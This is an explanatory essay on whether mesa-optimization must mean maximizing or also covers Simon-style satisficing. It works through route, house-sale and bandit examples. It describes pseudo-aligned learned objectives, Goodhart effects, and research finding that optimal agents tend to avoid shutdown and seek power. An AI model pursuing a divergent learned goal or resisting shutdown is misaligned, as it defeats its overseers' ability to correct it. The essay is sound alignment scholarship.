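# Satisficing versus optimizing in definitions of mesa-optimization

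## What mesa-optimization and satisficing mean

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model, such as a neural network, that itself searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces such a model. The term comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They took "mesa" as the Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta", because the learned search sits one layer below the training process that produced it. Satisficing is an older idea from Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited time and knowledge. He used the word for search that stops at the first option that is good enough.

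Hubinger and colleagues worried that a trained model might take extreme actions while trying to maximize its objective. But a trained network might instead search as Simon described, stopping once it finds an option that is good enough, which takes less computation. It is not obvious that the same worry applies to such a network.

### Training as a search

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out more or less random, so the network's outputs are useless at first. The programmers supply an objective function, which scores how well the network does (how few images it mislabels, say, or how much reward it collects in a game), and a learning algorithm. The usual learning algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly works out which small change to each parameter would improve the score and makes that change. Training is therefore a search, in which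 the learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, finds parameter settings that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and the criterion by which it selects models the base objective.

Most systems produced by an optimization process do no searching of their own. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which holds water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, though the cap itself doesn't compare alternatives. Similarly, training tunes an image classifier to label pictures correctly, but the classifier generally doesn't weigh up options when it labels them. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and good results alone do not show that it is one.

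A network could, however, run a search. The example in the paper is planning. Given a situation, the network generates possible plans, predicts how each would turn out, and looks for one that it predicts will bring about some desired result. No programmer has to put this in. If networks that plan earn better scores during training than networks that don't, gradient descent may arrive at parameters that implement planning. There are then two searches to keep apart. The search over parameters stops when training stops, while the search over plans runs each time someone uses the network. The network that runs this learned search is the mesa-optimizer, and the criterion by which it picks among plans is its mesa-objective. (The word does not refer to a little agent living inside the network. The network as a whole is the mesa-optimizer, because of the algorithm it implements.)

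The programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training. More than one criterion may have done so. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors happen to be red. An agent whose internal criterion is "reach a door" and one whose criterion is "reach something red" both collect full reward, so training scores cannot distinguish them.

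If the trained agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may reliably go to the blue doors. In that case it is robustly aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective in the new setting too. It may instead go just as reliably to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model pseudo-aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective matches the base objective on past training data but differs from it elsewhere. The agent might also get lost, which would be a more ordinary failure. Pseudo-alignment is worrying because the agent remains skilled in the new setting but uses that skill to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained for.

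Their other illustration is evolution, which they offer only as an analogy. Evolution selects organisms, roughly, for passing on their genes. It produced human brains, which search for ways to get what humans want. Humans do not much care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

Programmers can also introduce a flaw one step earlier, by writing a base objective that fails to capture what they want. The outer alignment problem is to align the base objective with the programmers' intentions, and the inner alignment problem is to align the mesa-objective with the base objective.

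### The four parts of a search

So far "search" has meant generating options and looking for good ones. To see where maximizing and satisficing differ, it helps to take the process apart:

- The **generator** proposes candidates, in some order and with some probabilities.
- The **evaluator** gives each candidate a score.
- A **ranking** or a **threshold** turns scores into a choice. A ranking compares candidates with one another; a threshold compares each candidate with a fixed standard.
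- The **stopping rule** determines when the search ends.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, make a similar division for human decisions, with separate building blocks for guiding a search, stopping it and making the choice. They point out that a decision-maker with limited time, attention or money needs a way to decide when to stop looking. A maximizing search also needs a way to stop, and in practice it stops when it runs out of candidates or time.

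Maximizing search ranks all the candidates it considers and returns the highest-scoring one. Satisficing search checks each candidate against a threshold (Simon's "aspiration level") as it comes up and stops at the first that passes. Both can use the same generator and evaluator.

Suppose a delivery van needs a route across town. The generator proposes ten, and the evaluator scores each from 0 to 100 for speed and cost:

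| Route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 41 | 58 | 35 | 72 | 66 | 49 | 88 | 53 | 94 | 61 |

Maximizing search scores all ten routes and returns route 9. Satisficing search with a threshold of 70 rejects the first three routes, accepts route 4 and stops, so it never scores the remaining six. The two searches return different routes even though the candidates and their scores are the same.

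Whether the two searches return different routes depends on the threshold and the order in which the routes are proposed. If the threshold is raised to 90, the satisficing search passes over routes 4 and 7 and also returns route 9. At 95, no route qualifies, so the search needs another rule, such as lowering the threshold or returning the best route seen. If the threshold stays at 70 but the generator proposes the routes in reverse, the search scores route 10 at 61, scores route 9 at 94, and stops. It has found the best route after two evaluations, without comparing it to any other route. Someone who saw only the van's choice could not tell which kind of search had made it.

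### Optimization pressure in bits

Thresholds of 70 and 90 both define satisficing rules, but the second is much more demanding. A common measure of this comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It takes the ratio of all possible outcomes to those at least as good as the one achieved, and the measure is the base-two logarithm of that ratio. By the same formula, a selection rule that accepts a fraction q of the candidates exerts log₂(1/q) bits of optimization pressure.

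If one of eight candidates is acceptable, q is 1/8 and the pressure is log₂(8), or 3 bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, from eight to four, then to two, then to one. The pressure would be 2 bits if two of the eight were acceptable, and about 20 bits if only one candidate in a million were.

For the van, a threshold of 70 accepts three routes in ten, which is about 1.7 bits. A threshold of 90 accepts only the best route, one in ten, so it gives the same 3.3 bits or so as maximizing. In the reversed list, the search with the threshold of 70 landed on the single best route, which also counts as 3.3 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. Only 1.7 of those bits came from the threshold, and the rest came from the order of the candidates.

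*Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes two weaknesses in the measure. It relies on a default distribution, which is an assumption about what would have happened without optimizing. It also uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so a route slightly better than its rivals counts for as much as one that is far better.

Hubinger and colleagues use bits to argue that training might favor learned search in the first place. Imagine an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own way of behaving. Training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of searching on the spot costs f(x) of them, and whatever is left goes into tuning the network's responses in advance, spread over all N situations. Each situation then gets

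(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Suppose P is 1,000 and a 10-bit search costs 400 bits to build (the figures are only for illustration). With 10 kinds of situation, a network that never searches gets 100 bits for each, and a network with the search gets 60 + 10 = 70. With 100 kinds, the first gets 10 bits and the second gets 6 + 10 = 16. Advance tuning thins out as the situations multiply, whereas the search is available at full strength in each. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it should carry little weight as a forecast. It also leaves open which kind of search training would build. A search can supply 10 bits by stopping at the first candidate that meets a one-in-a-thousand standard, or by ranking a thousand candidates and taking the top one.

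### Goodhart's law and power-seeking

The amount of pressure matters because objectives are rarely perfect. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once they use it to select options. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but a coach who selects only for height will pass over excellent players of ordinary height, and most of the very tall people on the team will be worse than their height suggested.

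This effect can occur even without picking the single tallest candidate. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, find it when they model selection as a cut-off that admits every option scoring above some level on the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the effect, in which pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, especially on how likely very large gaps are.

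Power-seeking is a separate concern, since it can arise even when nobody has made a mistake about the objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and count an action as power-seeking if it leads to states where the agent has more power. Money is an everyday example, because it helps with most things a person might want. In the paper's simplest example, each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3.

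Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, because being shut down removes the agent's other options. The proof concerns agents that act optimally, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the reasoning to a wider class of decision procedures.

Two questions remain about a trained network that searches and stops early. The first is whether it counts as a mesa-optimizer, since readers disagree about whether the definition requires maximizing. The second is whether stopping early reduces the risk, either by making the network exploit a flawed objective less than a maximizing one would or by giving it less reason to seek power.

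## Simon's account of search that stops at a good-enough option

Simon developed the idea of satisficing in the 1950s because he thought economists assumed people made calculations that nobody had ever seen them make. He wanted a procedure that a real person could follow, and the one he proposed specifies when a search stops and what happens when no option is good enough.

### Limits on knowledge and computation

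In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a puzzle from fieldwork in Milwaukee in the 1930s. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. They seemed to agree about the program's purpose but kept disagreeing over how to split the money between physical maintenance and play supervision. According to the economics textbooks, they should have shifted money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good an extra dollar did, and the two managers had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a patch of green in a gray city, and the other saw it as a place where children could play with adult guidance.

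In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon listed what the textbook account of rational choice requires. The decision-maker must know the possible outcomes of each action, often with their probabilities, and must be able to rank all outcomes on one consistent scale. The decision-maker must then compute which action scores highest. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this in choices of any complexity. He saw no reason to assume that the unconscious mind is a better decision-maker than the conscious one, though he granted that it might be.

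Simon also proposed treating these limits as part of the problem, because an animal's capacity to compute restricts what it can do, just as its top running speed does. In chess, for example, eight further moves by each player from a mid-game position can unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways. When Simon tried his simplifications on two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

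### Satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes

Simon's main simplification is to the payoff function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The textbook function can take any number of values, but his simplest version takes only two, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. He calls the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

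Because the decision-maker only has to tell satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, they can first pick out some satisfactory outcomes and then apply a cautious standard, accepting an action only if all its possible outcomes are among them. A chess player might look for a move that leads to a clearly won position and then check the opponent's replies. If any reply avoids such a position, the player drops the move and tries another.

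Simon then assumed that people often examine alternatives one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it, without worrying whether another move also forces mate. Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which players examine moves, so it would be hard to predict which mate a player would choose.

An obvious objection to the two-valued function is that it rates both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory prices for the house, though any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never face that choice, because the $16,000 offer may come first and require an answer before the other arrives. He also suggested that two values may approximate a finer scale well enough if gains beyond some point add little. The first reply seems to me stronger for a house sale, since an extra $9,000 usually matters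 to the seller.

Simon compared the simplification to a distinction in linear programming, a method for planning under constraints. Finding a plan that stays within the available labor and steel is a different task from finding the best such plan. Requiring the payoff to exceed some amount adds one more constraint to the first task. He thought the simplification might be good enough for practical purposes, provided the decision-maker set the required payoff at a reasonable level.

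### Selling a house in numbers

Suppose the seller would receive offers of $12,000, $14,000, $13,500, $16,000 and $25,000, in that order, and must answer each before the next arrives. If her aspiration level is $15,000, she accepts the $16,000 offer and never sees the $25,000 one.

In an appendix, Simon worked out how a fully informed seller would set her acceptance price. The best acceptance price for today equals the amount she can expect if she waits and acts as well as possible from tomorrow on. She finds it by starting from the last day and working backward.

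To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the third day. On day three she has to take whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so on day two she should reject anything below $15,000. Half of the day-two offers are above that, and these average $17,500. In the other half of cases she waits and gets $15,000 on average. Her expected price at the start of day two is therefore $16,250, so on day one she should reject anything below that.

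The calculation is short because the seller knows how likely each offer is. Simon pointed out that this requires virtually complete information about future offers, which real sellers lack. He expected a real seller to start with a high acceptance price, watch what offers come in, and adjust the price gradually without calculating probabilities. More generally, he proposed that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Lowering the level helps ensure that the search eventually finds an acceptable option, while raising it leaves fewer acceptable options, so the order in which they come up matters less.

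How quickly a seller lowers her level also matters. Two sellers face the same five offers and start at $20,000, but one cuts her level by $2,000 after each rejection and the other by $1,000.

| Offer | $12,000 | $14,000 | $13,500 | $16,000 | $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the faster seller | $20,000 | $18,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | (sold) |
| Level of the slower seller | $20,000 | $19,000 | $18,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 |

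The faster seller gets $16,000 and the slower one $25,000. But if the fifth offer had been $11,000, the slower seller would still not have sold her house.

Some evidence suggests that people sell this way. In their research review *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe an earlier study by Artinger and Gigerenzer of the online used-car market. Almost all the dealers started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. So one car can be cheaper than a nearly identical one at the same dealership because it has been there longer. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors cut their prices sooner.

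The study also found that an equilibrium model, of the kind economists derive by assuming fully rational sellers, fitted the average price and the spread of prices well. The researchers could distinguish it from the adjustment rule only by looking at how dealers changed their prices over time, which the adjustment rule predicted correctly and the equilibrium model did not.

### Several needs and no common scale

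A house sale is a simple case because every offer is a sum of money. Simon's harder example is choosing between jobs that differ in salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. To pick the best job, a person has to combine these features into a single number, which means deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon doubted that people generally have weights for such trade-offs. A satisficer doesn't need them, and can instead set a separate aspiration level for each feature and accept a job that meets every level.

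Suppose someone wants a salary of at least $50,000 and a commute of at most 40 minutes. A job paying $55,000 with a 30-minute commute passes, but one paying $90,000 with a 45-minute commute fails because a surplus on one feature cannot make up for a shortfall on another. The same rule works for a group whose members want different things, where an option passes if every member finds it satisfactory.

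Simon's 1956 follow-up, *Rational choice and the structure of the environment*, introduced the word "satisficing" and applied the idea to a much simpler creature. As Artinger and colleagues recount, Simon showed how an organism with very limited mental abilities could survive with a satisficing strategy suited to its surroundings. An organism that needs food and water doesn't have to work out how much water a given amount of food is worth. It can look for food until it has enough, and then look for water. It must be able to tell when each supply is running low, but it doesn't need a utility function that combines the two.

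This makes the contrast with maximizing less clear than in the delivery van example. Each of the van's routes had one score, so a maximizing search and a satisficing search could use the same evaluator. If an evaluator only checks several needs separately, there may be no highest-scoring option to return until someone assigns weights to the needs.

### Search as a generator and a test

Simon carried the same pattern into artificial intelligence with the computer scientist Allen Newell. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed the heuristic search hypothesis. It concerns symbol systems, which are systems such as computers that store and manipulate structures of symbols. According to the hypothesis, these systems solve problems by generating structures and progressively modifying them until they produce a solution. They have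 to work this way because their processing resources are limited.

On this view, a problem consists of a generator of candidates and a test for whether a candidate is a solution. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes.

Newell and Simon's example is a simple algebraic equation, such as 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. The test is to substitute a number for X and see whether the two sides are equal. A poor generator would propose numbers at random. A better one uses the form of the equation. It subtracts 2X from both sides to get 3X + 3 = 15, subtracts 3 to get 3X = 12, and divides by 3 to get X = 4. It never proposes a wrong answer, because its steps incorporate part of the test.

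Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Grandmasters could manage with so few because they knew which moves were worth considering, and most of their skill lay in generating those moves.

In the basic classical picture of AI search, each candidate either passes or fails a test. If X = 4 solves an equation, for example, no other number could solve it better, so there is nothing to gain by searching further. The search therefore doesn't maximize anything. It ends at the first candidate that passes, as it does in satisficing.

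Rankings also appear elsewhere in the lecture. In best-first search, for example, a program continues at each step from whichever partial solution looks closest to the goal. This ranking only guides the search, and the test still determines when it ends. Chess is a less clear case because programs cannot generate moves that are certain to win, so they evaluate possible moves with approximate measures of how promising each one is.

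The test can also require a maximum, for instance that no other route be shorter, but this is usually much more work to check. In the van's first search, checking whether a route reached 70 took one score, but checking whether it was the best would have taken all ten. A definition of mesa-optimization that mentions only search therefore leaves open whether the search must find a maximum.

Simon later used "satisficing" more broadly. In his Nobel lecture, he said that people can satisfice by finding either a satisfactory solution for a fairly realistic model of the world or the optimal solution for a simplified one. He and his colleagues had done the latter in a problem about production and inventories. They assumed that all the costs were quadratic, which made the best plan easy to compute. The plan was optimal under that assumption but at best satisfactory for a real company. In this broad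 sense, even a maximizing search can count as satisficing if its model of the world is crude, so the contrast between satisficing and maximizing depends on Simon's original, narrower sense.

### The objection from search costs

Many economists would say that satisficing is just optimization with the cost of searching included. In George Stigler's 1961 analysis of search, for example, a buyer should keep looking until the expected gain from another look no longer exceeds its cost.

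In the house example with no deadline, offers fall between $10,000 and $20,000 and each further day costs the seller $1,250. If she has an offer of $15,000, she has an even chance of a better one tomorrow, which would be $2,500 higher on average. The expected gain from waiting another day is therefore $1,250, the same as the cost. Her best policy is to accept the first offer of at least $15,000, which is also what a satisficer with that aspiration level would do.

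Simon conceded that adjustable aspiration levels might match optimal choice in the long run. But to calculate the best stopping point, the seller must estimate the costs and returns of searching, in a situation already too complex for full optimization. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe the resulting regress, in which optimizing under resource limits is a harder problem than the original and solving it also uses resources. They avoid this with an agent that doesn't reason about its limits. It samples options at random until its resources run out, and an observer can still describe its choices as a trade-off between value and resource use.

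I think the objection holds for behavior but not for the computation behind it, because training might give a network a well-chosen threshold without the network calculating one.

### When nothing reaches the aspiration level

In Simon's 1955 account, a decision-maker who finds nothing satisfactory can lower the aspiration level or look for more alternatives. Simon called organisms more persistent if they relied more on searching for alternatives. He informally gave students and friends a problem in which one option could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

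Other models predict that people will gamble. Suppose someone needs $100 by tonight and has two options. The first pays $80 for certain. The second pays $120 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages only $60. If the aim is to maximize the chance of reaching $100, the gamble is better, because the safe option can't reach it. If the person needs only $70, the safe option is better, because it is certain to pay enough. Only the aspiration level differs between the two cases.

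Artinger and colleagues trace models of this kind to Karl Borch, who in 1968 described a decision-maker trying to minimize the probability of bankruptcy. They find it counterintuitive that such models treat every outcome above the level as equally good. The models also treat every outcome below it as equally bad, so $80 is worth no more than $0 to the person who needs $100. A later model by Diecidue and van de Ven avoids this by adding a bonus for the probability of success to ordinary expected utility and subtracting a penalty for the probability of failure.

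The person gambles because they are maximizing the probability of success, which goes beyond Simon's procedure. Under his cautious standard, a person who needs $100 would reject both options, since neither guarantees it. They would then look for a third option or settle for less. So whether a satisficer takes risks after falling short depends on which rule it follows next.

Some animals do seem to switch. Studies of foraging have found that animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to fall short of what they need, and reliable ones when they expect to have enough. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, cite these studies and analyze a learning rule with a similar switch, called risk-sensitive satisficing. The agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option only by trying it. It values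 each option as

share of past trials × (average payoff so far − aspiration level)

and picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose the agent has tried option A 80 times, with an average payoff of 0.5, and option B 20 times, with an average of 0.4. If the aspiration level is 0.3, both options exceed it. A's value is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and B's is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the agent stays with A. If the level is 0.6, both fall short. A's value is 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 and B's is 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04, so the agent switches to B, even though B has the lower average. B's shortfall is larger, but it counts for less because the agent has tried B less often. The agent is taking a risk on an option it knows little about, which is different from accepting a gamble with known odds.

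Shinriki and colleagues simulated the rule with eight options whose payout probabilities were drawn at random, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They measured regret, the total expected loss compared with always choosing the best option. In one condition, they set the aspiration level halfway between the best option and the second best. Only the best option could meet that level, so satisficing and optimizing coincided, and regret was low. In another, they set the level at 1.0, which effectively no option could meet, so the agent never stopped exploring and its regret grew linearly. A version that lowered its level in response to the results had less regret.

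These are simulations, and the researchers have not compared the rule with the behavior of real animals or people. The rule is also a hybrid, since its goal is to reach a threshold but it picks the highest-valued option at every step. Still, the simulations illustrate how any satisficing search with a fixed threshold it can't reach can continue for as long as the generator keeps producing options.

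## Whether the definition of a mesa-optimizer requires maximizing

A classical AI search can end at the first candidate that passes a test, so a trained network can search without maximizing. The definition in the 2019 paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" covers a search that stops at a good-enough option, but parts of the paper's reasoning about risk assume a search that finds the best one.

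### The wording of the 2019 paper

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function" that the system explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by training. The paper's glossary uses "do well" instead of "score high". Neither phrase means "score highest". A delivery route that scores 72 out of 100 does well, even if another would have scored 94.

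Several examples in the paper fit the looser wording. Gradient descent counts as an optimizer, though nobody expects it to find the best possible parameter settings. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training a network to output a path through a long maze might produce a mesa-optimizer, because a general procedure for finding paths can be shorter to describe than a list of every turn. The path doesn't have to be the shortest, so the search could stop at the first one that reaches the exit. Hubinger and colleagues also allow for mesa-optimizers that behave well in training only because of some limitation in their search, such as too little computation.

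The third section of the paper is stricter. To describe how training relates to the mesa-objective, Hubinger and colleagues adopt the assumption that a mesa-optimizer computes an optimal policy for its objective. (A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation.) If B is the base objective and M is the mesa-objective, their formula is

θ* = argmax over θ of E[B(π(θ))], where

π(θ) = argmax over π of E[M(π | θ)]

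Here θ is the network's parameters, π is a policy, E is an expected value, and "argmax" means the choice that makes the expression largest. According to the first line, training finds the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. According to the second, a network with parameters θ follows the policy that scores best on its mesa-objective. In the maze with red doors, a network whose M rewards reaching doors and one whose M rewards reaching red things both get the top value of B, so the first line doesn't determine which one training finds.

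The same assumption appears in the paper's warnings. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a system might take "extremal actions" while trying to maximize its mesa-objective. In their conclusion, they suggest that a learned algorithm that isn't an optimizer might not push its objective so far that the outcomes stop being good. This contrast between optimizers and non-optimizers leaves out optimizers that stop well short of the extreme.

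The definition and the formula don't contradict each other, because the paper presents the optimal policy as an added assumption. But some of its conclusions depend on that assumption and others don't. For a satisficing search with aspiration level a, the second line would have to become something like

π(θ) = the first π from the generator with E[M(π | θ)] ≥ a

Training would then shape the generator and the threshold as well as the objective. One of the paper's main points would still hold, which is that training scores only the policy, so a wrong mesa-objective can go unnoticed as long as it produces good behavior in training. But the mesa-objective would no longer determine the policy by itself, as it does in the original formula, apart from ties. Two networks with the same mesa-objective could behave differently because one has a lower threshold or considers options in a different order.

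Satisficing also makes it harder to infer a system's objective from its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is what a system's behavior appears to optimize. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Evan Hubinger said he would hope that the two basically coincide in most models with a meaningful mesa-objective. In a satisficing search, they can easily differ. For example, the delivery van with a threshold of 70 took route 4, which scored 72, although route 9 would have scored 94. An observer who assumed that the van maximizes would wrongly conclude that its objective ranks route 4 above route 9.

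### The inclusive reading

On the inclusive reading, a trained network is a mesa-optimizer if it runs any search guided by an internal objective, whether or not it looks for the best option. Hubinger's explanation on AXRP supports this reading. He said that once a model searches a large space of options and selects among them by some criterion, the criterion becomes "an objective of sorts", because so much selection goes into satisfying it. His argument depends on the amount of selection, and accepting only options that meet a demanding threshold can involve as much selection as ranking the options and taking the best.

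Filan asked why the definition should concern a network's internal workings when training mostly selects for behavior. Hubinger replied that behavior in training can't distinguish the cases that matter, such as an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, its tendencies to favor some kinds of network over others that score equally well. To estimate what those biases favor, researchers need to know how the candidate networks work inside. Hubinger expects the biases to favor search, among other things, because a search procedure is simple to describe and works in many different situations. A search with a threshold also has these advantages.

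Filan also asked whether he was a mesa-optimizer, since he often acts on instinct or cooks just because he is hungry. Hubinger thought humans qualify, though not as a central example. Comparing every action with all the alternatives would take far too much computation, but people sometimes consider several strategies and choose those that meet their goals. This is close to Simon's account of human choice. A definition limited to maximizers would have trouble including humans, the best-known example of a mesa-optimizer.

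Recent writers also tend to use the term inclusively. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that performs an optimization by itself, for instance by planning in order to find a good answer. *Institutional AI* (2026) refers to learned models that become internal optimizers, without requiring them to find the best option. However, it describes their objectives as diverging from the training goals, whereas the 2019 definition also covers a mesa-optimizer whose objective agrees with the base objective everywhere.

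Another use of the term is even further from argmax. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* shows that a single simplified layer of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out one step of gradient descent on a regression problem, in which the task is to fit a formula to examples. Small trained transformers closely resembled this construction, and the paper concludes that they had become mesa-optimizers.

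A step of gradient descent usually improves a fit without perfecting it. Suppose the error is (w − 5)² and the network starts at w = 0, where the slope is −10. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 1 and the error falls from 25 to 16, while the lowest possible error is 0, at w = 5. If each layer performs one step, a one-layer network stops at 16 because it has no more layers. It is neither maximizing nor satisficing, since it hasn't reached the minimum or checked whether 16 is good enough.

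Readers disagreed about whether these networks are mesa-optimizers. In the discussion of *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the research, the commenter davidad took the research as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that the networks carry out the gradient descent step for one fixed objective and couldn't do it for a different one. If an optimizer doesn't have to be able to switch objectives, nostalgebraist argued, then any program counts as one, because one can always choose a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does.

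### A pass/fail test as an objective function

Nostalgebraist's objection also bears on satisficing. The definition requires an explicitly represented objective function, and a satisficing search may seem to have only a test. But a test can be written as a function. If s(x) is the score of option x and a is the threshold, let

O(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ a, and O(x) = 0 otherwise.

With a threshold of 70, the pass/fail function O assigns 1 to the van's routes 4, 7 and 9 and 0 to the other seven. Since 1 is the highest possible value, the three routes tie for best. A search that returns route 4 therefore maximizes O while satisficing on the 0–100 score.

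The objectives in the red-door example already have this form, with 1 for reaching a door (or something red) and 0 otherwise. If an agent searched for a plan certain to reach a door and stopped at the first such plan it found, that plan would be optimal under the door objective.

The two descriptions differ when no route meets the threshold. If the threshold is 95, O is 0 for every route, so they all tie for best and a system maximizing O could choose any of them, including route 3 with its score of 35. A satisficing search would reject them all and then lower its threshold or look for more routes.

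Satisficing and maximizing can also differ when outcomes are uncertain. The expected value of a pass/fail objective is the probability of passing. Suppose an agent finds a plan with a 90% chance of reaching the door. A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance will stop there. An agent that maximizes expected value will prefer a plan with a 99% chance, and then one with 99.9%, if it can find them. The 90% rule could itself be written as a pass/fail function. The satisficer would be maximizing that function, but not its chance of reaching the door. Whether a search maximizes therefore depends on which function counts as its objective.

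If any pass/fail function counted as an objective, everything would be a maximizer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap trivially optimizes an objective that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to everything else. They don't count this as a mesa-objective, because the cap doesn't use it to choose anything.

Nostalgebraist requires that an optimizer be able to switch objectives, which suggests a way to tell the cases apart. Suppose someone replaced the van's test with a test for low tolls, and the same search then returned a route with low tolls. The test would be a separate part that directs the search, and the search would be retargetable, meaning that changing the objective would change its choices. A bottle cap has no such part. By this standard, a pass/fail test is as much an objective function as a 0–100 score is.

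It may be hard to tell what a real network's objective is, even by inspecting its internals. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of a program written by a bad programmer, in which a variable named "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function named "my_maximizer" minimizes whatever it receives, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger said that the real objective is the negative of the one the names suggest, because what matters is what the algorithm does. A threshold could mislead researchers similarly. If they found part of a network that scored plans from 0 to 100, they might take a high score to be the network's objective and miss that the network stops searching at 70.

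### The maximizing reading

On the maximizing reading, a mesa-optimizer has to select the option that scores highest on its objective. Matthew Barnett seems to read the definition this way. He criticized the definition later in 2019 in a forum post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, and in the comments he described an optimizer as something that searches over strategies and outputs the one that "ranks highest" under an explicit objective function.

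The definition can be read as requiring maximizing because the argument about risk uses the argmax model. If the term is meant to single out systems that push an objective to an extreme, it should cover only those systems. A satisficing network would then fall outside the definition, and applying conclusions about mesa-optimizers to it would require a further argument.

If the definition requires maximizing, it has to specify which options the chosen one must outrank. In the formula, π ranges over every possible policy, and no real search can examine them all. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, which search only over the sequences of actions they can reach given their tools, memory and other limits, so a plan can be optimal only relative to those limits.

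The reading might require only that a search return the highest-scoring option among those it has evaluated, but every successful satisficing search does that. It stops at the first option that reaches the threshold, so every earlier option scored lower. For example, when the van accepted route 4, it had scored four routes at 41, 58, 35 and 72, and route 4 had the highest score.

A satisficing search stops once it finds a candidate that scores high enough, whereas a maximizing search normally continues until it runs out of candidates or time. A maximizing search can stop earlier only if it can prove that no remaining candidate scores better.

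Breadth-first search finds the shortest path through a maze with a pass/fail stopping rule. It tries all paths of one step, then all paths of two steps, and so on, and stops at the first one that reaches the exit. That path must be the shortest because every shorter one has already failed. The order in which the generator proposes candidates ensures this, so someone inspecting the program might find a test for reaching the exit but no function that scores paths by length.

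A more careful maximizing reading would therefore require a mesa-optimizer to keep searching as long as it has the resources and a better option might exist. This excludes ordinary satisficing but still covers breadth-first search. It is also much more specific than "score high" or "do well", so it is hard to defend as an interpretation of the 2019 definition. It works better as a description of the systems to which the argmax formula applies.

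### Search as the wrong criterion

Barnett objected mainly to the definition's focus on search, not to maximizing. He thought humans are clearly not mesa-optimizers under the 2019 definition, because most of the optimizing they do is implicit. In the comments he added that a person making a decision usually considers at most three or four alternatives, so most of the effort goes into coming up with them. Newell and Simon had reached a similar conclusion about chess grandmasters.

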